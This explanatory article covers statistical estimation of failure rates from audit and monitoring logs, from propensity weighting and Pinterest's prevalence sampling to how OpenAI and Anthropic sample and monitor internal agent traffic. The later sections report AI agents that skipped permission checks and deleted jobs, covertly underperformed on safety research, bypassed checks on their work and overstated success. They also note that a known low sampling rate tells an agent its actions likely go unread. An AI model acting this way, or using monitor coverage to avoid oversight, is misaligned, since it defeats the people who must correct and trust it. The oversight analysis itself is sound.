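Suppose 300 of 1,000 transcripts are failures, and experts audit each transcript with probability 0.1. If they happen to audit 110 transcripts instead of the expected 100, they will find about 33 failures. Dividing 33 by 0.1 gives an estimate of 330 failures, while dividing by 0.11, the share actually audited, gives 300. Using the actual share reduces the standard error of the estimate from about 52 to 43.

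In an addendum to their proof, Hirano and colleagues show where the gain comes from. With T equal to 1 for a reviewed item and 0 otherwise, Y as the outcome, X as the recorded features and β as the true average, each item contributes approximately

(T·Y/p − β) − (E[Y|X]/p) · (T − p)

to the error of the estimate. The first part is the error with the true probability. The second comes from estimating the probability, and it removes the part of the error that arises because chance selected too many or too few items with features X.

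The gain is small when failures are rare. For the 99,000 unflagged transcripts in the worked example, dividing by the actual share would reduce the standard error only from 222.5 to 221.9. *Predicting the Distribution of Treatment Effects* (2024) also finds lower variance with the actual share when everyone has the same known probability. In all these cases, chance alone decided which items with the same recorded features entered the sample.

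### When selection depended on something unrecorded

Hirano and colleagues assume that selection was unconfounded, meaning that it was unrelated to the outcome among items with the same recorded features. An unobserved confounder breaks this assumption because it affects both selection and outcome but isn't in the log.

Suppose employees send transcripts to experts more often when a customer has complained, and the log doesn't record complaints. The table shows 10,000 transcripts that look alike in the log.

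| | Transcripts | Failures | Probability of review | Reviews | Failures found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complaint | 1,000 | 300 | 0.5 | 500 | 150 |
| No complaint | 9,000 | 80 | 0.05 | 450 | 4 |
| All | 10,000 | 380 | 0.095 on average | 950 | 154 |

If the log records the complaints, the estimate is 150/0.5 + 4/0.05 = 380, which is correct. If it doesn't, the analyst can calculate only the average probability, 0.095, and the estimate is 154/0.095, or about 1,621. The weights still add up to exactly 10,000. A larger log would only make the wrong estimate more precise, because the error comes from mixing two groups.

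In the simulation by Jeunen and London described earlier, using estimated propensities often led to choosing the niche item, while using the true propensities led to choosing the better one. Their setup implies that, when the two groups of users are the same size, this mistake persists unless the recommender shows users the less suitable item at least 30% of the time. The choice of items then depends less on the missing information.

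A later paper from the advertising company Criteo, *Confounding is a Pervasive Problem in Real World Recommender Systems* (Merkov, Rohde and colleagues, 2025), offers a partial reply. It points out that a recommender chooses items using only information it has, so its operators can in principle log all of it. It argues that engineers create confounding themselves when they leave some of that information out of later models.

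In one simulation, a team adds a user feature to its recommender for a day and then drops it. The next model learns from that day's log without the feature, so it misjudges which items users like and the click rate falls. The rate recovers a day later because each model learns only from the previous day's log. If an A/B test keeps both versions running and they share a log, the version without the feature performs worse for as long as the test lasts. Separate logs solve the problem but give each model less data.

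This reply is encouraging when automated rules choose what to review. If a detector used the customer's account type, an analyst can include it when estimating the probabilities, as long as someone logged it. The reply is less helpful when people choose, because an employee may act on a phone call or a hunch that no system recorded.

An analyst who can't identify the confounder may still be able to put bounds on its effect. *Efficient and Sharp Off-Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) explains that a policy's value is not identifiable in this situation, but assumptions about the confounder's strength can give bounds on that value. If the company in the example were sure that every transcript had a review probability between 0.05 and 0.5, each failure found would represent 2 to 20 failures, for a total of 308 to 3,080. This range includes the true figure of 380, but the company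 can't confirm the assumption behind it from the log.

### Predicting outcomes instead

Some companies give up on propensities. In *Beyond IPS*, Malmir, Radwan and colleagues (2026) describe ad delivery at Meta, where the ad a user sees depends not only on a ranking model but also on auctions, audience targeting, caching and business rules. The logs don't fully record the effects of these other factors. They write that propensities in such systems are "typically neither logged nor well-defined".

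Their starting point is the direct method. It trains a reward model on the log to predict the click probability of any combination of user and ad, then asks which ad a new policy would have chosen on each logged visit and averages the predictions. The predictions may be poor for ads that the old policy rarely showed. Malmir and colleagues therefore train the reward model to focus on the impressions that the new policies would produce:

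1. They run all the candidate policies on the logged visits and list the ads each would choose.
2. They train a classifier to guess whether an impression came from the log or from a particular candidate.
3. They divide the classifier's probability for each candidate by its probability for the log, and average these ratios over the candidates. With a single candidate, for example, probabilities of 0.75 for the candidate and 0.25 for the log give a ratio of 3.
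4. They use the average ratio, up to a maximum, as the impression's weight in training the reward model.

With click probabilities between 0 and 1, they prove that the following bound holds for all N candidates at once with high probability:

|estimated value − true value| ≤ overlap error + μ + √(log(2N/δ) / 2m)

The overlap error is the reward model's error on impressions that resemble the log. The cold-start mass, μ, is the share of a candidate's impressions that the log hardly covers. The last term reflects the limited number of visits, m, in the evaluation. In that term, δ is the accepted probability that this part of the bound fails. For six candidates, 20,000 visits and a δ of 0.05, the last term is about 0.012. More data can shrink the first and last terms, but not μ.

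Tests of the method used 350 simulated trials and live traffic from a large ad system. The live test compared five candidates, so a random guess would pick the best one 20% of the time. A second version of the method adds a correction based on the reward model's errors on logged impressions. It works much like the prediction-based estimator described earlier, but uses the classifier's ratios in place of known probabilities.

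| Method | Best policy chosen, simulation with low overlap | Simulation with high overlap | Live traffic | Average error in value, live traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighting by the classifier's ratios, no reward model | 60% | 71% | 24% | 4.1% |
| Ordinary reward model | 67% | 96% | 36% | 14.1% |
| Reward model trained on the mixture | 81% | 98% | 40% | 11.6% |
| Ordinary reward model, with correction | 82% | 100% | 38% | 1.9% |
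| Mixture reward model, with correction | 90% | 99% | 44% | 2.0% |

The new training method helped most when the old and new policies overlapped least. On live traffic, it improved the choice of policy only slightly. The policy estimated to be best led the runner-up by 0.15% on average, and their ranking reversed in 24 of 50 random subsamples. Malmir and colleagues therefore conclude that the candidates should go to an A/B test.

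The last column matters more for oversight, because a company usually wants to know how many failures there are, not only which detector is best. The reward models alone were off by more than 11%, and correcting them with observed outcomes produced most of the improvement.

Malmir and colleagues also give a rule for deciding when to run a live test. The company sets the largest loss Δ that it would accept from choosing the wrong policy, and trusts the offline result only if

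2 × (largest μ among the candidates) ≤ Δ

The rule is very cautious. Even in the high-overlap simulations, the average μ was about 12%, so the rule would require an A/B test unless the company could accept a loss of 24 percentage points in click probability. The actual average loss in those trials was close to zero. The rule also assumes unlimited data and an accurate classifier, and the researchers haven't tested it in live operation.

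In a review log without a random audit, however, the rule's caution is justified. The experts have read only flagged transcripts, while the policy being evaluated is to review everything, so μ is 99%. A model trained on the flagged transcripts would have to extrapolate to estimate how often the others fail. Outcome models don't solve the problem of unrecorded complaints either. A model trained on the 950 reviews would learn a failure rate of 154/950, or 16.2%, and predict the same 1,621 failures as the estimated propensities.

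### Choosing a remedy for an oversight log

| Gap in the log | Remedy | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities are missing, but scores, thresholds and rule versions remain | Recompute them | The scores come from the runs that decided each route |
| Scores and flags are missing, but draws remain | Use the audit alone | The draws decided the audit, and experts read every selected transcript |
| The audit rate is missing, but each stratum's size and number of reviews remain | Divide by the share reviewed | Only chance decided which transcripts in a stratum reached experts |
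| People chose the transcripts and logged their reasons | Estimate the probabilities from those reasons | The log includes everything that affected both selection and failure, and every kind of transcript had some chance |
| Some groups have very few verdicts | Predict the missing verdicts | Reviewed and unreviewed transcripts with the same features fail equally often |
| People chose for unrecorded reasons, or the rule contained no chance | Run a new random audit | The unread transcripts still exist |

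A new audit can often cover past transcripts as well as future ones. A review company can read a transcript from last March if it kept the text, whereas an advertising company can't go back and show a user a different ad.

Suppose the company in the worked example has lost every route, score, draw and probability, but knows which 1,990 transcripts experts read. It can treat these as a fully read group, so the 305 known failures each have a weight of 1. It then draws a random 1% of the other 98,010 transcripts, about 980, for experts to read. They find about 5 of the 495 remaining failures, each with a weight of 100, so the estimated total is 305 + 5 × 100 = 805 failures. The standard error is about 221, almost the same as with the original log, and the estimate no longer depends on the old selection rule.

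If the company still has the detector's scores, the prediction-based estimator described earlier can make such an audit more precise. *Robust-by-Design Distributional Learning from Contaminated Samples* (Gligić and Farahi, 2026) uses a similar correction and suggests choosing the sample size by first running a small pilot audit and measuring how much the corrections vary.

If the company has deleted the unread transcripts, a new audit can measure only current outputs. Applying its result to the earlier period would mean assuming that the model, its users and the detector's blind spots haven't changed since.

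## What measurement and monitoring systems record in practice

Pinterest has published the fullest account of a live system built on recorded selection probabilities. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company estimates the share of views that went to content that broke a given policy. The system has run daily for more than a year.

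Content-safety teams call this share the prevalence. If C is an item's number of views that day, and Y is 1 for an item that violates the policy and 0 otherwise, then

prevalence = Σ C·Y / Σ C

An item with a million views counts a million times as much as an item with one view, whereas each transcript counts once in the failure rate in the worked example.

### How Pinterest selects content to label

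Each item gets a sampling weight

w = C^ν · (s^γ + ε)

where s is a risk score from the models that Pinterest uses to enforce its policies. In production, ν and γ are both 1, so the weight is the number of views times the risk score, plus a small floor. An item with 10,000 views and a score of 0.02 has a weight of about 200, and an item with 100 views and a score of 0.9 has a weight of about 90. New items without a score get a typical one, such as the day's median. The floor ε keeps every item's probability above zero.

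Pinterest then draws a sample of fixed size m by weighted reservoir sampling:

1. For each item, the system draws a random number U between 0 and 1.
2. It computes a key, −log(U)/w, which tends to be smaller for items with larger weights.
3. It keeps the m items with the smallest keys seen so far and discards the rest.
4. At the end, it stores the largest key it kept, the cut-off τ.

The system has to hold only m items in memory, although the day's content can run to tens of millions.

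The cut-off gives a good approximation of each item's inclusion probability. An item enters the sample if its key is no larger than τ, which happens when U is at least e^(−wτ). The probability of that is

π ≈ 1 − e^(−wτ)

If τ is 0.00001, an item with a weight of 200 has a selection probability of about 0.2%, and a viral item with a weight of 300,000 has a probability of about 95%. An analyst can work out these probabilities months later from the stored weights and one extra number per day, τ. The results are approximate because τ depends on the day's random numbers.

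For small samples, Dobi and colleagues also give the shortcut w/Σw, which omits the sample size m. This doesn't affect ratios, because m cancels, but an estimate of the total number of violations based on the shortcut would be m times too large.

### The estimate and the stored record

Dobi and colleagues write the estimator for the simpler case in which the system draws items one at a time and can draw the same item twice. Each draw selects an item with probability p = w/Σw, and

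estimated prevalence = Σ (C·Y/p) / Σ (C/p)

where both sums run over the sampled items. With Pinterest's settings, the views cancel out of C/p, and each sampled item simply counts in proportion to 1/(s + ε). An item with a score of 0.02 counts about 45 times as much as one with a score of 0.9.

Suppose a sample of 10,000 items contains 190 violations that all scored 0.8 and 9,810 other items that all scored 0.2. The raw share of violations is 1.9%. The weighted estimate is (190/0.8) / (190/0.8 + 9,810/0.2), or about 0.48%.

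For each daily run, Pinterest stores:

- the IDs of the sampled items, with their weights and their views broken down by segment, such as country, age of the content, or part of the site
- the language model's label and reasons for each item, with the versions of the model, prompt and policy
- the width of the confidence interval, the share of violations in the sample, and the effective sample size, which measures how much precision uneven weights cost
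- the number of tokens used and the cost

Recording views by segment lets Pinterest estimate prevalence in search results or in a single country without drawing another sample. The stored weight also preserves the risk score, since dividing the weight by the number of views gives s + ε. The published list doesn't include the random numbers or the scores of unsampled items, though Pinterest may keep both elsewhere.

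At Pinterest, a language model labels the whole sample, and people validate a random subsample drawn with the same probabilities. When the weekly figure moves enough to trigger an alert, policy specialists also check the violations that influence the estimate most and study widely viewed violations that recur from day to day. Those checks help explain the change, but Pinterest relies on the random subsample to estimate how often the language model is wrong.

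### Evidence from production

Pinterest compared its method with sampling by views alone over a year of daily runs, using the same labeling budget for both. The share of violations in the sample was 6.0, 11.4 and 10.8 times as high with Pinterest's method in three policy areas.

The gain in precision is smaller, because an interval's width shrinks at best in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of violations found. These increases could therefore narrow the intervals by at most 59% to 70%. Dobi and colleagues don't publish the production intervals for the two methods side by side, but they give typical budgets of 50,000, 100,000 and 10,000 labels a day for the three areas. With those budgets, Pinterest expects to detect changes of 5% to 6.5% in the weekly level. The audit in the worked example, with 990 expert reviews a week, has a standard error of 45%. Pinterest can afford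 so many labels because a language model produces them at roughly a twentieth of the cost of human review.

Pinterest keeps its prevalence figures confidential, and nobody knows the true levels, so the production results can't show whether the estimates are accurate. Support for their accuracy comes from the mathematics of the weights and from simulation.

### Evidence from simulation

Dobi and colleagues simulated a population of 300,000 items, 0.5% of them violations, and drew 500 samples of 10,000 items under each condition. Risk scores averaged 0.8 for violations and 0.2 for other items. To imitate an outdated risk model, they made the two groups' scores more similar.

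| Simulated condition | Violations in the sample | Interval width |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling by views alone (γ = 0) | 0.5% | about 1.85 |
| Views times score (γ = 1) | 1.9% | 1.00 |
| Same, moderate score drift | 1.2% | 1.27 |
| Same, severe score drift | 0.8% | 1.63 |
| Views times score to the fourth power (γ = 4) | 20% | 2.9 |

Under both levels of drift, the average error stayed below 0.3% of the true prevalence, while the intervals widened by 27% and 63%. Even the badly degraded score gave slightly narrower intervals than using no score. Favoring risky items too strongly in sampling did more harm than drift. With γ at 4, violations made up a fifth of the sample, but a few items with very large weights dominated each estimate.

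The simulated drift was fairly mild in one respect, because few violations received scores close to zero. Suppose a new kind of violation makes up 0.1% of views and gets a risk score of 0.001, while the average score across all views is 0.2. A daily sample of 100,000 drawn in proportion to views alone would contain about 100 of these violations, but also weighting by score would reduce that to an average of 0.5. The sample would contain none on about three days in five, and on a day with one, that item alone would add 0.2 percentage points to the estimate. The estimate would still be right on average, but it would be a poor way to detect new violations. If 30% of the draws ignored the score, as in Lin and colleagues' mixture, the sample would contain about 30 of these violations.

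When Pinterest replaces its risk model, it runs the measurement with both the old and new scores, and sometimes also without scores. The estimates should agree within their margins of error, because the weights correct for whichever scores determined the selection. In production, changing the scores has modestly affected the margins of error and hasn't shifted the estimates. This is the most direct production evidence that the weights work, although Dobi and colleagues report it without figures. A company that uses its detector's scores to set audit rates could run the same check whenever it updates the detector.

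### Errors in the labels

Correct selection probabilities do nothing about wrong labels. Suppose the labeler recognises a share r of violating views and wrongly marks a share f of acceptable ones. If the true prevalence is θ, the measured prevalence is

r·θ + f·(1 − θ)

When violations are rare, the second term can be as large as the first. The table applies the formula to a million views with a true prevalence of 0.1%, an r of 90% and an f of 0.1%.

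| | Views | Labeled as violations |
|---|---|---|
| Violating | 1,000 | 900 |
| Acceptable | 999,000 | 999 |
| All | 1,000,000 | 1,899 |

The measured prevalence is 0.19%, almost twice the true figure, and about half of the apparent violations are false. Missed violations distort the estimate less, because missing half of them only halves their contribution to it, while false positives can multiply the total many times over. Pinterest therefore tunes its prompts to reduce false positives first.

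The same arithmetic applies when experts read transcripts. The audit in the worked example covers 990 unflagged transcripts, of which about 985 are sound. If experts wrongly labeled 0.5% of the sound transcripts as failures, they would add about five false failures to the five real ones, and the estimate of missed failures would double from 500 to about 1,000.

If r and f are known, the Rogan–Gladen correction, which epidemiologists developed for screening tests, recovers the true prevalence:

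θ = (measured prevalence − f) / (r − f)

The false positive rate, f, is hard to measure precisely when it is small. If f is 0.1%, checking 10,000 acceptable items would produce about 10 false positives. The uncertainty in that count alone would give a corrected prevalence of 0.1% a standard error of about 0.035 percentage points. Reducing the standard error to 0.01 percentage points would take more than 120,000 checks.

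The checks also have to use the same kind of sample as the estimate. A false positive on an item with a score of 0.02 counts 45 times as much as one on an item with a score of 0.9, so an error rate measured on examples chosen for convenience could be badly misleading. Pinterest normally reports the uncorrected figure and applies the correction when f reaches about a tenth of the measured prevalence or when labeling bias approaches the smallest change the metric can detect. Dobi and colleagues note that the false positives are usually borderline and rarely harmless, but still count them as errors because the metric is supposed to follow the written policy.

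Different language models also make different mistakes. In one policy area, Gemini 3.1 Pro recognised 4 percentage points more of the violations than a single trained reviewer, and Claude Opus 4.6 recognised 14 points fewer. Switching from Gemini to Claude could therefore make violations appear to fall. Human labels vary too. A majority vote of three reviewers scored about 3 points higher on F1 than a single reviewer.

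### Meta's prevalence metric

Meta's *Prevalence* (2025) describes a similar measure for Facebook and Instagram, also based on samples of views. For some types of violation, Meta samples more heavily where violations are more likely. If people saw a type of violation more often in Groups than in Feed, for example, Meta would give views in Groups a higher probability of selection. Human reviewers label the samples. Two reviewers may label the same item, with a third to settle disagreements.

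Meta publishes its results as 95% ranges, such as 0.18% to 0.20%. A range that narrow would require a simple random sample of about 730,000 views, or fewer views with well-chosen sampling rates. For very rare violations, Meta gives only an upper limit, such as 0.04%. A random sample of about 7,500 views would support that limit if none of them contained a violation.

The metric covers parts of the two services that account for more than 90% of views, and it excludes private messages. Meta also doesn't sample every part of the services for every type of violation. If the unsampled views stay in the denominator, the metric in effect counts them as free of violations. The public description explains why sampling rates differ but omits the rates and sample sizes, so outsiders can't recalculate the ranges.

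### OpenAI's monitor for coding agents

AI developers have begun to publish similar details about how they monitor agents they use internally. *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) reports on a system that OpenAI described in March 2026. After an agent finishes a session, a monitor based on GPT-5.4 Thinking reads the whole trajectory, meaning the conversation and the agent's reasoning and tool use. Within 30 minutes, the monitor assigns a category and a severity level, and suspicious cases go to human reviewers.

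In five months, the monitor processed tens of millions of trajectories. It raised about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts, many of them from deliberate tests by OpenAI staff. No real conversation reached the highest severity level. The monitor covered more than 99.9% of traffic.

The coverage of more than 99.9% is the probability that the monitor reads a trajectory, and the probability that a person reads it is far smaller. If there were 20 million trajectories in total, 1 in 20,000 led to a moderate alert. According to Tarre, people see only interactions that appear problematic, partly to protect employees' privacy. Trajectories that the monitor classifies as harmless therefore have no chance of human review by this route, and the verdicts can't be used to estimate how many problems it misses. OpenAI acknowledges that it can't yet confidently measure the monitor's false-negative rate on real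 traffic.

The monitor flagged every interaction that employees had reported independently, as well as others they hadn't, which is some evidence that it misses few problems. It would be strong evidence if employees noticed a representative share of the problems, but they may report mostly obvious ones, which a monitor would also find easily. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* reported that the company's monitors had mostly missed a model's tendency to do worse work on some safety research without disclosing it.

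A random audit would give OpenAI a direct estimate, but if people read 3,000 trajectories and found no problems, as many as 20,000 of the 20 million trajectories could still have them.

### Anthropic's sampling rates

Anthropic has published the rates at which its monitors sample different kinds of internal traffic. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026) is a security blogger's summary of the company's report on February to July 2026, and it lists these rates.

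| Internal traffic | What the monitor reads | Share sampled | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extended-thinking replies from common agent scaffolds | reply only | 100% | 1 |
| Extended-thinking replies with signs of tool use | reply only | 5% | 20 |
| Consequential tool calls from common coding scaffolds | prompt and reply | 25% | 4 |
| Other internal traffic with signs of tool use | prompt and reply | 0.2% | 500 |
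| All other traffic | prompt and reply | 0.02%, inconsistently | unknown |

If the monitor raised three flags in the traffic sampled at 0.2%, we would expect about 1,500 flags had it read all of that traffic. We cannot make this calculation for the last row because the sampling rate was inconsistent, which leaves no known rate to divide by.

These rates also determine only what the monitors read. A second stage removes apparent false alarms, and researchers then review about 50 trajectories a week. The summary doesn't describe a random audit of trajectories the monitors didn't flag, so it's unclear whether Anthropic conducts one.

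The unit of sampling matters a great deal because the 25% rate applies to tool calls, while people review trajectories. If the draws are independent, the monitor has a 25% chance of reading some of a trajectory with one consequential call and a 94% chance of reading some of a trajectory with ten. To count trajectories, an analyst would need to know how many calls each one contains and whether those calls shared a random number.

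According to ai.rud.is, the cybersecurity incidents that led Anthropic to raise its estimate of misalignment risk all occurred in traffic sampled at 0.2%. For an incident that took 100 requests, sampling each request independently would give an 18% chance of selecting at least one, while sampling whole trajectories would give a 0.2% chance of selecting the incident. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that the company monitored some high-risk evaluations, partly in real time, but generally ran only automated reviews on a sample of evaluation transcripts afterwards. A letter from the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, says that by Anthropic's account the earliest incident happened in April 2026 and went unnoticed for about three months. Anthropic has since extended its monitoring to most other internal use of agents based on its leading models,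 so the rates in the table may no longer apply.

Anthropic found that some human reviewers had wrongly dismissed automated warnings about flawed training environments as false alarms, so those environments stayed in use longer than they should have. If a log keeps dismissed flags, a second person can review a sample of them. In its *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026), the company had said that it hadn't quantified how well its checks on training environments worked, and that they hadn't caught every problem in time.

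### Traffic without records

In another incident in the summary, contractors who gave feedback on Anthropic's models exchanged about 133 million messages with them from May 2025 to April 2026 while the filters that block dangerous biological content were off. The setting that turned off the filters also stopped the system from logging what they would have flagged, so none of this traffic reached review.

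Anthropic still had transcripts and later searched them with a newer model, Claude Sonnet 5. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, 757 of them from Anthropic's own teams. Anthropic set aside deliberate testing and found no evidence of concerning misuse in the remaining 62. Because the search used a different classifier, it can't show what the original filters would have caught, and what it missed is also unknown.

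In the second case, an employee whose use of AI was neither logged nor covered by offline monitoring gave an agent an open-ended task on a sensitive computing cluster. The agent started other agents that skipped permission checks, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic learned of the incident from the deletion. It believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to confirm this.

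### Tests with planted attacks

People rarely see unflagged traffic, so developers also test their monitors with synthetic attacks, which are transcripts written to contain the kind of harm a misaligned model might do. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, by the AI policy research organisation GovAI, argues that outsiders can't judge the systems from the published results. Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag these attacks, but not how many get through the later filters to a person. GovAI knew of no developers other than Anthropic and OpenAI that had published information about offline monitoring.

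The missing stages could change the picture considerably. Suppose a monitor samples 25% of the relevant traffic and flags 90% of the attacks it reads, the filter passes half of those flags, and reviewers recognise 80% of the attacks they see. People would then identify 0.25 × 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.8, or 9%, of all attacks, although the published detection rate would be 90%. GovAI recommends that companies report:

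- the share of outputs they monitor in each type of deployment
- the share of synthetic attacks that reach human review
- the share of those that reviewers escalate
- the delay between an attack and its detection

It also warns that these figures are informative only if the synthetic attacks resemble real ones. A random audit avoids that problem by using real traffic, but it is likely to miss very rare events.

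Companies have some reason to withhold details of their monitoring. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic removed specific weaknesses in its monitoring from the public report to keep them out of search engines and training data. Sampling rates are less sensitive if nobody can predict which calls will be sampled, since knowing that a monitor reads a quarter of tool calls doesn't help an agent tell which ones. But if the published rate were 0.2%, an agent could infer that any single action is very likely to go unread.

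### Coding sessions from public repositories

Researchers outside these companies can study only the transcripts they can get. *SWE-chat*, a public dataset, contains about 6,000 sessions between open-source developers and coding agents, collected automatically from public repositories. An August 2026 study used Claude Opus 5 to judge 8,600 sessions from this dataset and the researchers' own traffic. It found that 1.9% of the SWE-chat sessions had severe cases of agents weakening or bypassing checks on their work, and 1.8% had severe cases of agents overstating their success.

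The judge read every session, but people read only some of them. While refining the judge's instructions, the researchers ran it on 100 randomly chosen sessions and checked cases that it rated severe. They also compared its verdicts with a small hand-labeled set. A second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, then challenged each severe rating, and the researchers reviewed disagreements between the two models. This removes false positives, which matter most when a behavior is rare, but the second model could not find severe cases that the judge had missed.

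The percentages describe these sessions and can't be weighted to represent coding agents in general, because nobody knows the probability that a developer's session ends up in a public repository. Sessions from the same person also tend to be similar. One user, whose projects may have had unusually explicit review rules, accounted for almost half of the severe cases of bypassed checks.
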